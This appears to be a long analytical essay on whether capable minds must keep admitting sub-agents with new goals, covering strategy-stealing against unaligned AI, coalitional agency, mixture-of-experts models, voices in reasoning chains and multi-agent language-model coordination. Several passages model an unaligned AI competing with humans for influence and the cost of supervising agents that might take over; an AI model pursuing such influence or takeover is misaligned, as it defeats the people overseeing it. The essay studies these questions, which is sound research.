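Suppose the newcomer understands something that the agents with the existing goals don't. Benson-Tilsen replies that if one agent can have this understanding, another could have it too. Those agents could therefore acquire it themselves, and would have no good reason to give up any control in exchange. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption and thinks it is "mostly true".

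The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move and follow that strategy herself, as if she had gone second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to competition between people and an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that doesn't want what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence, like money, is useful for many purposes. If an AI that wants paperclips would begin by building power stations,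 people could build them too and decide later what to use them for.

The most obvious exception that Christiano and his readers discuss is that people may fail to build AI that works for them. People who care less about the distant future than an AI does will also start with less of the influence that matters, although Christiano expects this to give the AI only a one-time advantage. He also worries that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Wei Dai adds that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. But they wouldn't need to understand it themselves if they had the AI Christiano describes in the same discussion, which would work for them and know everything its unaligned rivals know about which resources are useful.

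Christiano explains that he meant the assumption as a premise for an argument, whereas Benson-Tilsen asserts that it mostly holds. Benson-Tilsen also applies it to competing goals within one mind, which copy understanding rather than the plans for gaining influence that Christiano's competitors copy.

This makes Wei Dai's exception more serious. People who can't follow a strategy can leave it to an AI that can, provided it really works for them. The equivalent within a mind would be new understanding that served the existing goals and brought none of its own. According to the enthymeme's second premise, no such understanding exists, so a defender of the enthymeme could accuse Benson-Tilsen of assuming that the premise is false.

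Benson-Tilsen answers by asking how the newcomer came to understand what it knows. Suppose a company hires a chemist because it sees no other way to learn chemistry. If she learned it from books without changing her goals, then an agent can gain understanding without gaining new goals, and the founders could do the same. If she could learn it only by taking on a partner with his own goals, we can ask the same question about him. To avoid an endless regress, somebody must have learned something directly. The argument for open coalitions therefore works only if agents are strong enough to discover difficult things but too weak to absorb what other agents have discovered. He calls this a strange "only middle-sized agency" assumption.

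The regress shows that the existing goals could learn what the newcomer knows, but not that they could do it cheaply. The chemist may have studied for ten years. In the earlier example, a coalition could achieve 100 by itself and 150 with a newcomer's understanding, so it could offer the newcomer up to a third of the total. If it can acquire the understanding itself at a cost of 10, it has 140 without the newcomer. It will then admit the newcomer for a share *s* only if

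150 × (1 − *s*) > 140,

which means that *s* must be less than one fifteenth. The largest acceptable share depends on how much it costs to learn alone.

| Cost of learning alone | What the coalition has without the newcomer | Upper limit on the newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 140 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 120 | 20% |
| 50 or more | 100 | 33⅓% |

A risk-neutral newcomer that would lose nothing extra in a failed revolt wants a share at least as large as its chance of seizing everything. When the coalition had no other way to learn, it could gain by admitting a newcomer with a one in five chance. If it could learn alone by giving up 10 units of value, it would do better to do that than to admit any newcomer with a chance above one in fifteen. The coalition may still gain by admitting weak newcomers, but it has little reason to share the mind with strong ones.

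A coalition may also be able to choose what a newcomer wants. Ngo reports that Garrabrant convinced him he had conflated the idea that a large agent has obligations to the agents that already exist with the idea that it grows by merging smaller agents rather than creating new ones inside itself. A coalition that merges with an existing agent has to accept that agent's goals as they are, but one that creates a new agent might give it only goals the coalition already has. The difficulty is making sure the new agent keeps those goals.

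### What it costs to keep researchers in line

Anna Salamon, one of the people from whom Benson-Tilsen thought he had heard the argument, describes this difficulty in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (2024). She doubts that every mind will become a VNM-agent, or expected-utility maximiser, as it grows more intelligent. In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents that also care about other things. Salamon answers that such an agent might do best by creating agents with different concerns.

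Salamon imagines a mind whose only goal is to map one branch of mathematics, which she calls B. Mapping other branches would help, and supervision takes resources, so the mind might get more done by creating researchers who love mathematics in general and leaving them partly unsupervised. She compares this to a company that hires brilliant young scientists to be creative on its behalf. The company often has to spend much more if it also wants to be sure they won't disrupt its goals.

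Suppose the mind can run either 100 unsupervised researchers or 50 researchers with a supervisor each. The supervised ones work only on B. The unsupervised ones follow their curiosity, and 60 per cent of their work turns out to help with B. The mind then gets 60 units of useful work without supervision and 50 with it. If one supervisor could watch four researchers, the mind could run 80 supervised researchers, and the unsupervised ones would keep their advantage only if more than 80 per cent of their work helped with B.

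Unsupervised researchers might also take over, after which nobody would work on B. If the probability of a takeover is *p*, the mind's expected gain from leaving them unsupervised is 60 × (1 − *p*). This is better than assigning one supervisor to each researcher only if *p* is less than one sixth.

Supervision also changes the earlier calculation. If keeping its own learners loyal takes another 20, the coalition needs 30 in total to learn alone, and it can offer a newcomer up to a fifth instead of a fifteenth. Salamon's reply therefore gives the coalition a better reason to tolerate other goals. But her mathematical mind still wants only to map B. It lets its researchers do other mathematics because stopping them would take more resources, and it has no obligation to them. If supervision became easy, it could take their freedom away. The sketch shows how a mind with one fixed goal might create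 agents with other goals, which is less than the enthymeme claims.

Byrnes relates Salamon's example to a list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* of situations in which an agent can best achieve its final goals by changing them. In one of these, a goal takes too many resources to store or process. Byrnes would broaden this case to include any practical problem in making a mind work well. He guesses that such problems will matter less to powerful artificial minds than to people, because those minds will be able to change themselves in ways people can't. Salamon replies that some limits come from physics or mathematics. For example, it may always be easier to check a proof than to find one.

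That example partly supports Byrnes, since supervision is easy wherever checking is easy. But checking a proof shows only whether it is correct, not whether the researcher should have been working on something else. Salamon's other point is stronger. A mind thinks to learn things it doesn't know, so it may be unable to prepare for everything that could upset its goals. She says she is really not sure whether even a very powerful mind could do this without sacrificing too much.

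She also points out that a single-minded agent has problems of its own. An economy gains power over time without a fixed utility function, but she knows of no mathematics that explains how it could protect itself against invaders and thieves. She also knows of none that explains how a single-minded agent could avoid "mind cancers", in which new goals take over parts of its processor. If both kinds of mind have to use resources to police themselves, the case for keeping newcomers out depends on which of them uses fewer.

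### Concepts that do not fit together

Ngo gives another reason why acquiring a newcomer's understanding may have serious drawbacks. In his exchange with Cole Wyeth, he argues that different parts of a mind may think in concepts that hardly overlap, and that forcing them all into one framework has drawbacks. He compares this to uniting political factions into one party, which usually ignores some things the factions thought important.

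Suppose a captain's weather chart indicates a calm night, but an old sailor tells her the sky looks wrong. He can't say what is wrong in terms of pressure and wind speed. If the captain accepts only objections stated in those terms, she has to ignore his warning. She does better to let both the chart and the sailor influence her decision, without first restating one in the other's terms. Similarly, Ngo wants one part of a mind to be able to say that it can't criticise a clever plan in the plan's own terms, but that its rules of thumb predict failure.

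Ngo grants that a good enough planner could do without such warnings. The chess program Stockfish calculates so far ahead that it can safely make moves that break every ordinary rule of good play. He thinks a mind could ignore the warnings only if it planned in the real world about as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he considers well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

This is a good reason to doubt that understanding is always easy to copy. A mind may have to keep a newcomer's understanding in its own terms and consult it in pursuing its existing goals, as the captain consults the sailor. But separate concepts don't imply separate goals. The sailor and the captain both want to reach port, so she can rely on him without giving him a say in where the ship goes. Ngo's point supports a mind with many ways of thinking, but the argument still needs a reason to believe that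 each of them comes with its own aims.

### If the newcomers are not agents

New understanding can also change what someone wants without introducing anything like an agent. A man who learns to taste wine begins to care about differences he couldn't detect before, and spends money on them. His new taste didn't bargain with his other goals, and the threat of punishment wouldn't have deterred it.

If new values are usually like this, trade and negotiation don't apply to them. Benson-Tilsen accepts that strong minds might still have no fixed goal, but the reason would not be that their sub-agents had agreed to keep admitting more.

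A mind could still judge by its existing goals whether learning was worthwhile. Suppose new understanding would raise the mind's total from 100 to 150, but divert a fifth of it to new tastes. The old goals would then get 120, which is more than before, but if 40 per cent were diverted they would get only 90. They break even at one third, the same limit as for a newcomer that demanded a share, but here nobody can bargain the share down. A mind might accept many such changes because each was worth it, and end up with quite different values. But no contract would oblige the new tastes to help the old goals in return.

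Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether there are cases between agents and things that are clearly not agents, and whether some version of the argument could work for them. Such cases probably exist if agency comes in degrees, as *Notes on Compositional Agency* takes Levin to believe. But an in-between newcomer would have to combine several of the abilities in the table. It would need enough independence to insist on a share, and its understanding would have to be hard for the others to acquire.

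*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026) offers a possible model. It starts from a distinction in biology between organisms that can reproduce by themselves and "scaffolded" reproducers, such as viruses and genes, which rely on machinery that isn't their own, and asks whether the same distinction applies to agency. The woman's wish to write a novel might be a scaffolded agent. It can make plans and promises, but only by using her language and foresight, which her other goals use too. This lets it bargain but makes it less separate. It can't easily withhold its understanding from the rest of her, so it has little to bargain with.

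Genes suggest a more promising version. They have no foresight and can't make agreements, but the "parliament of genes" still suppresses many of the cheats among them. So things that are much less than agents can hold a coalition together, at least where selection has acted over many generations. But the argument also needs the existing goals to seek new members because they expect to learn from them, and genes don't do that.

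### One fixed aim under changing descriptions

Benson-Tilsen suspects that when a learning mind seems to change its values, it is often still pursuing one fixed higher-order aim and only improving its description of what it wants. In a comment on *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), his essay on what a mind needs to have a goal, he gives the example of picking blueberries. To like blueberries, he has to know what they are, and he learned this by handling them. His liking therefore depends on his hands and eyes as well as on whatever part of him does the wanting, so it can't stay exactly the same while everything around it changes.

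On this view, the mind has a fixed goal, which is to keep finding out what its goals refer to and then pursue that. When its list of goals changes, Benson-Tilsen sees no conflict or trade-off, only a mind resolving an ambiguity in what it wanted all along. Someone who checked the list every year might instead think that new members were joining a coalition.

Ngo's medieval believer is a hard case for this view. He hopes to get his soul into heaven, but then decides that there are no souls. According to *Coalitional agency*, if he kept the goal unchanged, he would have to base his actions on more and more contrived stories in which God existed. He would also have to preserve much of his old worldview to make sense of what he wanted.

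In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how one wants the world to be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate", but it explains the believer's problem. The believer's world model and his goal both included souls. Once he removes souls from his world model, nothing he could do would make the world match his goal.

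Reinterpreting a goal is easier when the old word refers to something. The warden who learned that dolphins are mammals still knew which animals she had been protecting, but the believer has no soul he could examine to find out what he had been trying to save. *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* describes how a mind in such a crisis could work out which goals would explain its past behaviour in the new terms, and then adopt them.

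Suppose the believer fasted, gave to the poor and was ready to die for his faith. The substitute goal that Ngo mentions, avoiding torture, doesn't explain this very well, since martyrs accept torture. A wish for his neighbours' respect explains it better, but he may be appalled to think he lived for that. He then needs a further rule for deciding which explanations of his past to accept. In a later note to the essay, Benson-Tilsen says that such rules must count as part of the goal itself. He adds that they may depend on the whole mind and be impossible to spell out, and that if so, his idea of a distinct element that specifies a mind's goal is "just confused".

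This makes his suggestion hard to test. Whatever the believer ends up wanting, we can credit him with a hidden rule that led him there. The rule explains something only if we could have discovered it before he lost his faith.

Suppose a priest asks two believers what they would do if there were no heaven. The first says he longs for heaven because nobody suffers there, so he would try to reduce suffering on earth. Years later he loses his faith and becomes a physician. We can reasonably say that he had the same aim throughout and now understands it better. The second refuses to read sceptical books because he is afraid of what he might come to want. He loses his faith anyway and becomes a merchant who cares only about money. Benson-Tilsen's suggestion fits the physician well. But the merchant, while he still believed, foresaw the change and tried to prevent it, which is hard to explain if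 all he stood to lose was an ambiguity.

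## Whether capable minds are built from sub-agents

A mind's goals can bargain over newcomers only if some of those goals are agents. Ngo expects this to be true of any mind that has to form new concepts, because its parts will think in different terms and each must be able to object to the others' plans. Cole Wyeth doubts this because he thinks learning and natural selection favour whatever helps a system form beliefs and reach its goals, and will turn most sub-agents into components of a single machine. Both are predicting what learning and selection produce, so we can check their claims against real systems.

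### Where the division into parts stops

If every agent consists of agents, the division never ends. Wyeth adds that this definition might not distinguish agents from other things. An ice cube consists of water molecules that hold together, and each molecule consists of atoms that hold together, so "parts that cooperate, all the way down" would describe an ice cube as well as a mind.

Ngo answers that the division stops at parts with tasks so simple that they rarely need a new concept. One such part might recognise shapes in the visual field, and another is the sub-agent that picks up a cup. In a domain that small, he says, planning hardly differs from following a rule of thumb.

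*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a second criterion, which Ngo suggested privately. A part counts as a sub-agent only if it has situational awareness, meaning it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its own purposes. The cup-picker fails this test because it takes no account of the other parts of the mind. This criterion stops the regress, but it also limits Ngo's project. He hopes for a theory that describes agents the same way at every scale, but such a theory might apply to countries, people and worldviews and not to the simplest parts of a mind.

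### Agents without sub-agents

The basic chess program shows that an agent can do without sub-agents, but it doesn't learn. Wyeth's better example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a learning program that approximates AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so MC-AIXI-CTW considers a limited class of explanations and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Its beliefs are separate from its goal, which is just a reward signal, and it has no parts that bargain with each other. Wyeth says it can learn a wide variety of games from scratch with very little tuning.

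This refutes the claim that every adaptable agent has sub-agents. Ngo makes a narrower claim about minds that invent concepts. He thinks agents with separate beliefs and goals, as theorists now describe them, can't invent concepts. He also points out agents often learn a habit by trial and error before they have any idea why it works. For example, a baker may let her dough rest because the bread turned out better the last time she did. Her habit works well, but it is hard to describe as a choice based on beliefs about dough.

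Wyeth concedes part of this. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, uses a network to suggest promising moves to search. He accepts that such a network blurs the line between the program's beliefs about how the game works and its goals. But this doesn't divide the program into several agents.

Wyeth and Ngo agree that a mind that could plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess would act like AIXI, whatever it was made of. Wyeth therefore asked whether Ngo's coalitions were only a way of building something that acts approximately like an ordinary agent with beliefs and goals. If so, he found the idea quite plausible. Ngo said they were more than that, because nobody knows what it means to act "approximately" like such an agent while one's concepts are still changing. He also admitted that he has no worked-out theory of the robustness that sub-agents are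 supposed to provide. Without one, it is hard to test whether that robustness requires sub-agents.

A mind might also get the benefits of a coalition without being one. One reader suggested that a single agent could listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. A queen who follows her council's advice, for example, benefits from many points of view, but she decides whom to consult, and the councillors share none of her power.

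A real coalition can also be clumsy. *Coalitional agency* mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organisational rot, in which an organisation's departments become so entangled that it works worse and worse. Ngo admits that a coalition risks this because many sub-agents weigh in on each decision. He suggests clearly separating their responsibilities or reorganising them from time to time, but sub-agents may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

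Wyeth later partly changed his mind. Bayesian learning, the standard account of learning, starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict well. Its usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true, and Wyeth became less confident that this assumption ever holds for an agent that is part of the world it is predicting. He now regards Bayesian learning as one of several ways to combine advice from experts who may each be only partly right. Another is a method by Garrabrant that resembles the prediction market Ngo proposes for a mind's beliefs. But Wyeth still uses the Bayesian approach when he can list a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and he remains unconvinced by coalitional agency.

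His change of mind supports Ngo's case about beliefs more than his case about goals, because an expert can give useful advice about the weather without wanting anything from the person who asks.

### Cells, kidneys and the man o' war

Ngo has supported his view by pointing out that animals consist of many cells, each of which can be thought of as a sub-agent. Wyeth thinks geometry explains why animals have so many cells. A cell takes in food and gets rid of waste through its surface. If it became ten times as wide, its surface would grow a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold, so each unit of volume would have a tenth as much surface. Large animals would therefore need many cells even if coalitions had no other advantage. Computers don't have this problem, and they are built from transistors, which have no goals.

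Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, gives a different reason why living things have parts that act for themselves. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system adapts, and he proves that the adaptability of each level of a system is limited by the level below it. A platoon, for example, can't change its tactics if its soldiers can do only what their original orders specify. He argues that in most current AI systems only the upper levels of software adapt, whereas in an animal the cells and tissues adapt too.

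The theorem supports Ngo less than it seems to, because it requires the lower level to have many possible behaviours but not to have goals. A potter can make more shapes from soft clay than from a brick, even though clay has no goals. Showing that the parts must be agents would require a further argument that only agents can make good use of the many possible behaviours.

Organs are a problem for the view that agency grows steadily with scale. Garrabrant points out that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does. A white blood cell hunts bacteria, whereas a kidney filters whatever blood arrives. *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes to Levin the view that a person consists of parts with slightly less agency than the whole. On that view, organs should have less agency than people but more than cells. Bennett would probably dispute the comparison, since he regards tissues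 as goal-directed and calls organs "a sort of middle management layer". Even so, an animal can apparently consist of agents at one level, such as cells, and of something closer to machinery at the next, such as organs.

One of Wyeth's examples is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small, specialised organisms. One forms the float, while others sting prey, digest it or reproduce, and none can survive alone. Wyeth thinks it is best to treat the colony as one ordinary agent, because its members work together so well that we can predict its behaviour without knowing that it has members.

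The better a coalition works, the less its behaviour reveals about its members, as with the couple whose bargaining weights stay fixed. To identify the members, an observer has to look inside the system or wait until their relative power changes, as it does when a honeybee colony loses its queen.

The man o' war is weaker evidence for Wyeth's other claim, that agents in a close coalition turn into parts of a machine. Its members all grow from a single fertilised egg, so they are genetically identical. In Gardner and Grafen's analysis, this is the case where the members' interests coincide and the group most clearly counts as one agent. The man o' war therefore shows what happens when the parts have no conflicting interests, but Ngo's sub-agents have different goals.

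Wyeth takes the dispute to be about behaviour. Finding that each neuron in a brain has a little agency of its own wouldn't vindicate Ngo if the brain as a whole still acted like an ordinary agent. Ngo would be right only if the sub-agents were large enough to negotiate and their compromises made the whole act in ways that no expected-utility maximiser would.

### An economy as another kind of optimiser

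Salamon's candidate for something that does act in such ways is the economy she describes in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, which has no fixed utility function. Its members have different goals, and their influence changes as they gain and lose money. She uses Garrabrant's explanation of why this breaks the independence axiom.

Suppose Ann and Ben both want a vacant plot in their town. Ann has £60 and would plant a garden, while Ben has £50 and would build a workshop. Ann outbids Ben, and the town gets a garden. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood that would ruin the plot. Ann dreads floods, so she spends £20 on sandbags. If the flood doesn't come, she has only £40 left, and Ben outbids her. The risk of a flood was the same for the garden and the workshop, but it reversed the town's choice between them.

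Under Critch's rule, members also gain or lose influence as events unfold, but the shifts happen because members disagree about the odds. Ann and Ben may agree on the odds of a flood, and Ann still ends up with less influence in dry years because she cares more about what happens in wet ones.

The economy is a better example of a coalition than the man o' war, since its members clearly have separate goals. But they were agents before they began to trade, so the economy shows that agents can form a capable system, not that every capable system needs them. Salamon calls it only a "maybe-example" because she is unsure how an economy could defend itself, for instance against people who want to take over its central bank, though she notes that city-states sometimes managed to. Unlike a bare market, a city-state has an authority that can raise an army and punish thieves, which makes it closer to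 a Leviathan.

The "mind cancers" she fears in single-minded agents raise the same doubt. Bennett describes mathematically one way a group can break up like this. He assigns each part a set of policies it can follow, and the group has a common identity only if at least one policy belongs to every set. Suppose three musicians can play at 80–110, 100–130 and 90–120 beats per minute. They can play together at 100 to 110. If a conductor forbids the second to play below 115, no tempo suits all three, but the second and third can still play together without the first. Bennett calls this split "cancer-like". His model shows that too much control from above can split a group, but it doesn't explain how an economy or a mind would resist an attack.

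Salamon also suggests that a mind may look like an expected-utility maximiser only over a narrow range of situations, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat. For example, someone who watched Ann and Ben's town only in years without a flood warning would see it choose gardens over workshops every time.

### Experts inside a language model

Wyeth also appealed to machine learning, where the best systems didn't look like coalitions to him. The top game-playing programs weren't ten programs combined, and "mixture of experts" models didn't seem worthwhile to him. Ngo chose not to argue about these examples because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions differed too much to settle the matter in writing.

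The remark about mixtures of experts no longer holds, since many large language models now use this design. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only about 22 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. In many of the model's layers, a small component called a router scores separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", and activates the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore store more knowledge without much more computation per word.

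Despite their name, these experts aren't sub-agents. Training adjusts all of them, along with the router, to reduce one shared measure of error. An expert has no reward of its own, doesn't choose which words it receives, and can't object to what the others do. Developers often have to correct the router during training because it would otherwise send nearly everything to a few experts and leave the rest idle. An idle expert does nothing to get more work, so it fails Ngo's test of situational awareness.

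Bennett draws a similar distinction for computer hardware. Engineers can spread a task over many processors without giving any of them independent control, and a processor doesn't pursue any objectives once it's removed. The same reasoning seems to apply to an expert in a language model. The design's success therefore shows that specialised parts are useful, which Wyeth had underestimated, but it is little evidence about goals. If a language model has sub-agents, they probably aren't its experts.

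### Voices in a chain of thought

Other researchers have looked for inner voices in language models' writing. Reasoning models write a long "chain of thought" before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They had another language model look for signs of conversation, such as questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them.

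The reasoning models' texts contained far more of these behaviours. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 34.5 percentage points more likely to include questions followed by answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. They were also 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective. The judge also tried to count the voices in the texts and describe their personalities. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who rechecked the assumptions. It found seven in DeepSeek-R1's rewrite of a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire.

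Kim and colleagues checked the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86), and in debates between two people it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check can't show how often the judge would find several voices in one person's writing. It found only one voice in one of DeepSeek-V3's answers, so it doesn't always find several.

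The conversational style also seems to help. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that involved combining given numbers to reach a target, and accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

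They also trained a small model on such puzzles. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself, although they rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. In another experiment, some models first learned from worked solutions written as dialogues, and others from correct solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 150 steps of training on the puzzles, one model that had started with dialogues solved 40 per cent of them, while its monologue-trained counterpart solved about 18 per cent.

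This is good evidence that switching between approaches and challenging them improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that the voices have goals. The judge was instructed to count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a person checking her own arithmetic might write the same thing. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle. Those extra checks may explain part of its improvement without any society of voices.

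The experiments also rewarded each chain of thought as a whole, so no voice was rewarded for winning an argument. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether a voice would give up accuracy to gain influence, or keep the same aims from one problem to the next. A novelist can write a convincing quarrel between two characters without containing two people who want different things. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

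During training on the puzzles, changes of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. If something like a coalition was at work, it became less visible as the model improved, which fits Wyeth's view rather well. But the decline fits equally well with a single reasoner that had learned which methods to try first.

### Groups of language models

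One can also start with separate agents and ask whether they form a whole. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether their total was too high or too low.

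The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 300 and each of the ten agents guesses 25, for a total of 250. If they all raise their guesses by 10, the total becomes 350, and if they all then lower them by 10, it returns to 250. They reach the target if five of them raise their guesses by 10 and the other five stay at 25.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, they received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

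He then looked for synergy, meaning information that several things provide together but not separately. Two switches that control the same light are a simple example. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of one says nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both settle it. One of Riedl's tests calculates

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

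where *V*ₜ is the group's total error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts the next error better than all the separate guesses do when one adds up what each reveals.

Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed this test individually at the usual 5 per cent level, no more than one would expect by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from tests that pool the groups, which found it in all three conditions. The agents' guesses reliably helped to predict the group's later error only when the agents were told to think about one another. Even then, the guesses of three agents provided hardly more information than those of the most informative two.

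The groups' success rates didn't differ significantly across the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (overlapping information in the agents' behaviour) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to check the common claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts, and interprets redundancy as "goal alignment". But redundancy measures overlap in what the agents do, and the rules had already given them all the same goal.

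Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought. He treats it as a structural property that very simple systems can have. The two light switches, for example, have synergy but no goals. He also used only one task and didn't try to show that a group does better than a single agent.

The pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues came closer to testing for goals, because it changed what the citizens wanted and checked whether a one-agent model could predict the result. A similar experiment on a reasoning model might reward one of its apparent voices differently from the rest and test whether that voice began to shift the answers toward what it was rewarded for. But the different rewards might also create the divided interests the experiment was meant to detect, since the training in Kim and colleagues' experiments gave the voices nothing to compete for.

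## Human societies and cosmopolitan values

The members of a human society are certainly agents with different goals, whereas the voices in a language model may not be agents. Society is also the best case for the argument that a strong mind keeps admitting new goals. A town that needs a surgeon has to train one of its children or attract someone from elsewhere, because it can't just teach the baker surgery. The surgeon will want a hospital and a decent salary, and may also want a different mayor. Children also improve on some of what their parents teach them and want things their parents never wanted. Strong new ideas mostly come from new people, so the premise that new understanding brings new goals is close to true of a society, although people can learn from books without changing their aims.

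In *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that the argument seems to work for humans "in some manner". Since humans are our only example of general intelligence, he thinks this is either substantial evidence about other minds or the result of something peculiar to humans. He favours the second explanation.

### Why people make good partners

Benson-Tilsen lists several special features of humans, most of which make it easier to strike the kind of bargain with a newcomer described earlier. In that example, a coalition can achieve 100 by itself and 150 with the newcomer's understanding, so it can offer her up to a third of the total. She wants a share at least as large as her chance of seizing everything.

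People are built alike but know different things. Their similarity helps them guess what a stranger wants and whether she is bluffing, and their different knowledge gives them something to trade. They are also similar in strength, so a newcomer has little chance of taking over a town and will settle for a small share. Hobbes noticed that this similarity in strength makes it dangerous to dominate others, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help.

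People also depend on each other to survive. A surgeon who seized the town would still need its farmers, who might stop working for her. If that cut the value of her prize from 150 to 30, a 40 per cent chance of winning it would be worth 12, and she would accept any share above 8 per cent. Without this dependence, a newcomer with a 40 per cent chance of winning was too dangerous to admit.

Then there is affection. If the townspeople value each unit the surgeon gets at a fifth of a unit of their own, they gain by admitting her as long as

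150 × (1 − *s*) + 0.2 × 150 × *s* > 100,

which raises the largest share they would offer from a third to about 42 per cent.

Finally, people readily adopt each other's values, a process Benson-Tilsen calls "fusional negotiation". A man who marries into a family of sailors may tolerate boats at first and later come to love them, while the family takes up his chess. They then have less to bargain about. The goals in Benson-Tilsen's Leviathan only agree to help each other, so they could stay as different as they were at the start.

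### The fixed skull

These features help explain how people can live with newcomers, but not why they continue to need them. Benson-Tilsen attributes this need to humans' fixed skull size, by which he means a low limit, similar for everyone, on how much intelligence can fit in one place. A larger head might not remove the limit if the brain still had limited ability to rewire itself.

If a problem requires mastery of twelve fields, and each field takes ten years to learn, someone with a forty-year working life can master only four of them. Solving the problem therefore takes at least three people, each with their own aims. A ruler who wants it solved has to let other people think and accept whatever other aims they develop.

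If the ruler's mind could grow without limit, she could learn all twelve fields herself. Making new people would no longer be the main way to get strong new ideas or new ways of producing ideas. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a few people could then run a "creative totalitarianism". This would undermine Popper and Deutsch's argument that a dictator stifles progress, because the dictator could supply the creativity herself.

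The argument for admitting newcomers might still hold in a weaker form. Learning twelve fields one after another would take the ruler 120 years, whereas twelve specialists could learn them in ten. If she couldn't learn faster by growing, she might share some power to save those 110 years. She would offer less power as learning alone became easier, as in the earlier calculation of what a coalition would give up for knowledge it could acquire itself.

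### Division of labour and the cost of talking

Division of labour could explain a society of specialists even if skull size did not limit human brains. Someone who does one job all day gets better at it and wastes no time switching between tasks. But this explains only why a society has many workers, not why their aims differ. A ruler who could copy herself could train each copy in a different field, and at first all the copies would want what she wants.

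This suggests that Benson-Tilsen's explanation is incomplete. A ruler with an ordinary human brain would have less need of other people's ideas if she could copy herself. Humans can't do this, so they can only get more help from people who have wills of their own. An artificial mind that runs as software could be copied, so it would have less reason to accept strangers, even if each copy could hold only a limited amount. The copies might develop different aims as they learned different things, but a ruler who could copy herself would still start with a great advantage over one who had to recruit strangers.

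The cost of communication makes a single large mind more attractive. Suppose every pair of colleagues has to talk for one hour a week to keep their work consistent, and each person works forty hours. A team of *n* people then has

*n* × (40 − (*n* − 1)) = *n* × (41 − *n*)

hours left for the work itself. Ten people have 310 hours and twenty have 420, but thirty have only 330. Beyond twenty-one, each extra colleague costs the team more time than he contributes. A mind that held all the knowledge itself would avoid these meetings, so it might do better to grow than to recruit.

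Whether a mind can avoid splitting into specialists depends on whether its parts can share knowledge more easily than colleagues can. If they can't, the mind might split too, but its specialists could still share one aim, like the captain and the sailor. Human societies are therefore good evidence that open coalitions can work among agents that are limited, similar in strength and impossible to copy, but much weaker evidence about minds that are none of these things.

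### Three things called cosmopolitan

A coalition can have an open structure, follow a policy of openness because it benefits from doing so, or have members who value other minds for their own sake. None of these implies either of the others. It is easy to assume that they always go together because many human societies admit strangers, benefit from them and care about them to some extent.

A coalition can keep admitting new kinds of people even when this neither profits its members nor reflects any concern for the newcomers. For example, a town's ancient charter might grant full citizenship, including a vote, to anyone who has lived there for a year and a day. The citizens might dislike strangers and lose money by admitting them, but continue to do so because they have never been able to agree on a new charter.

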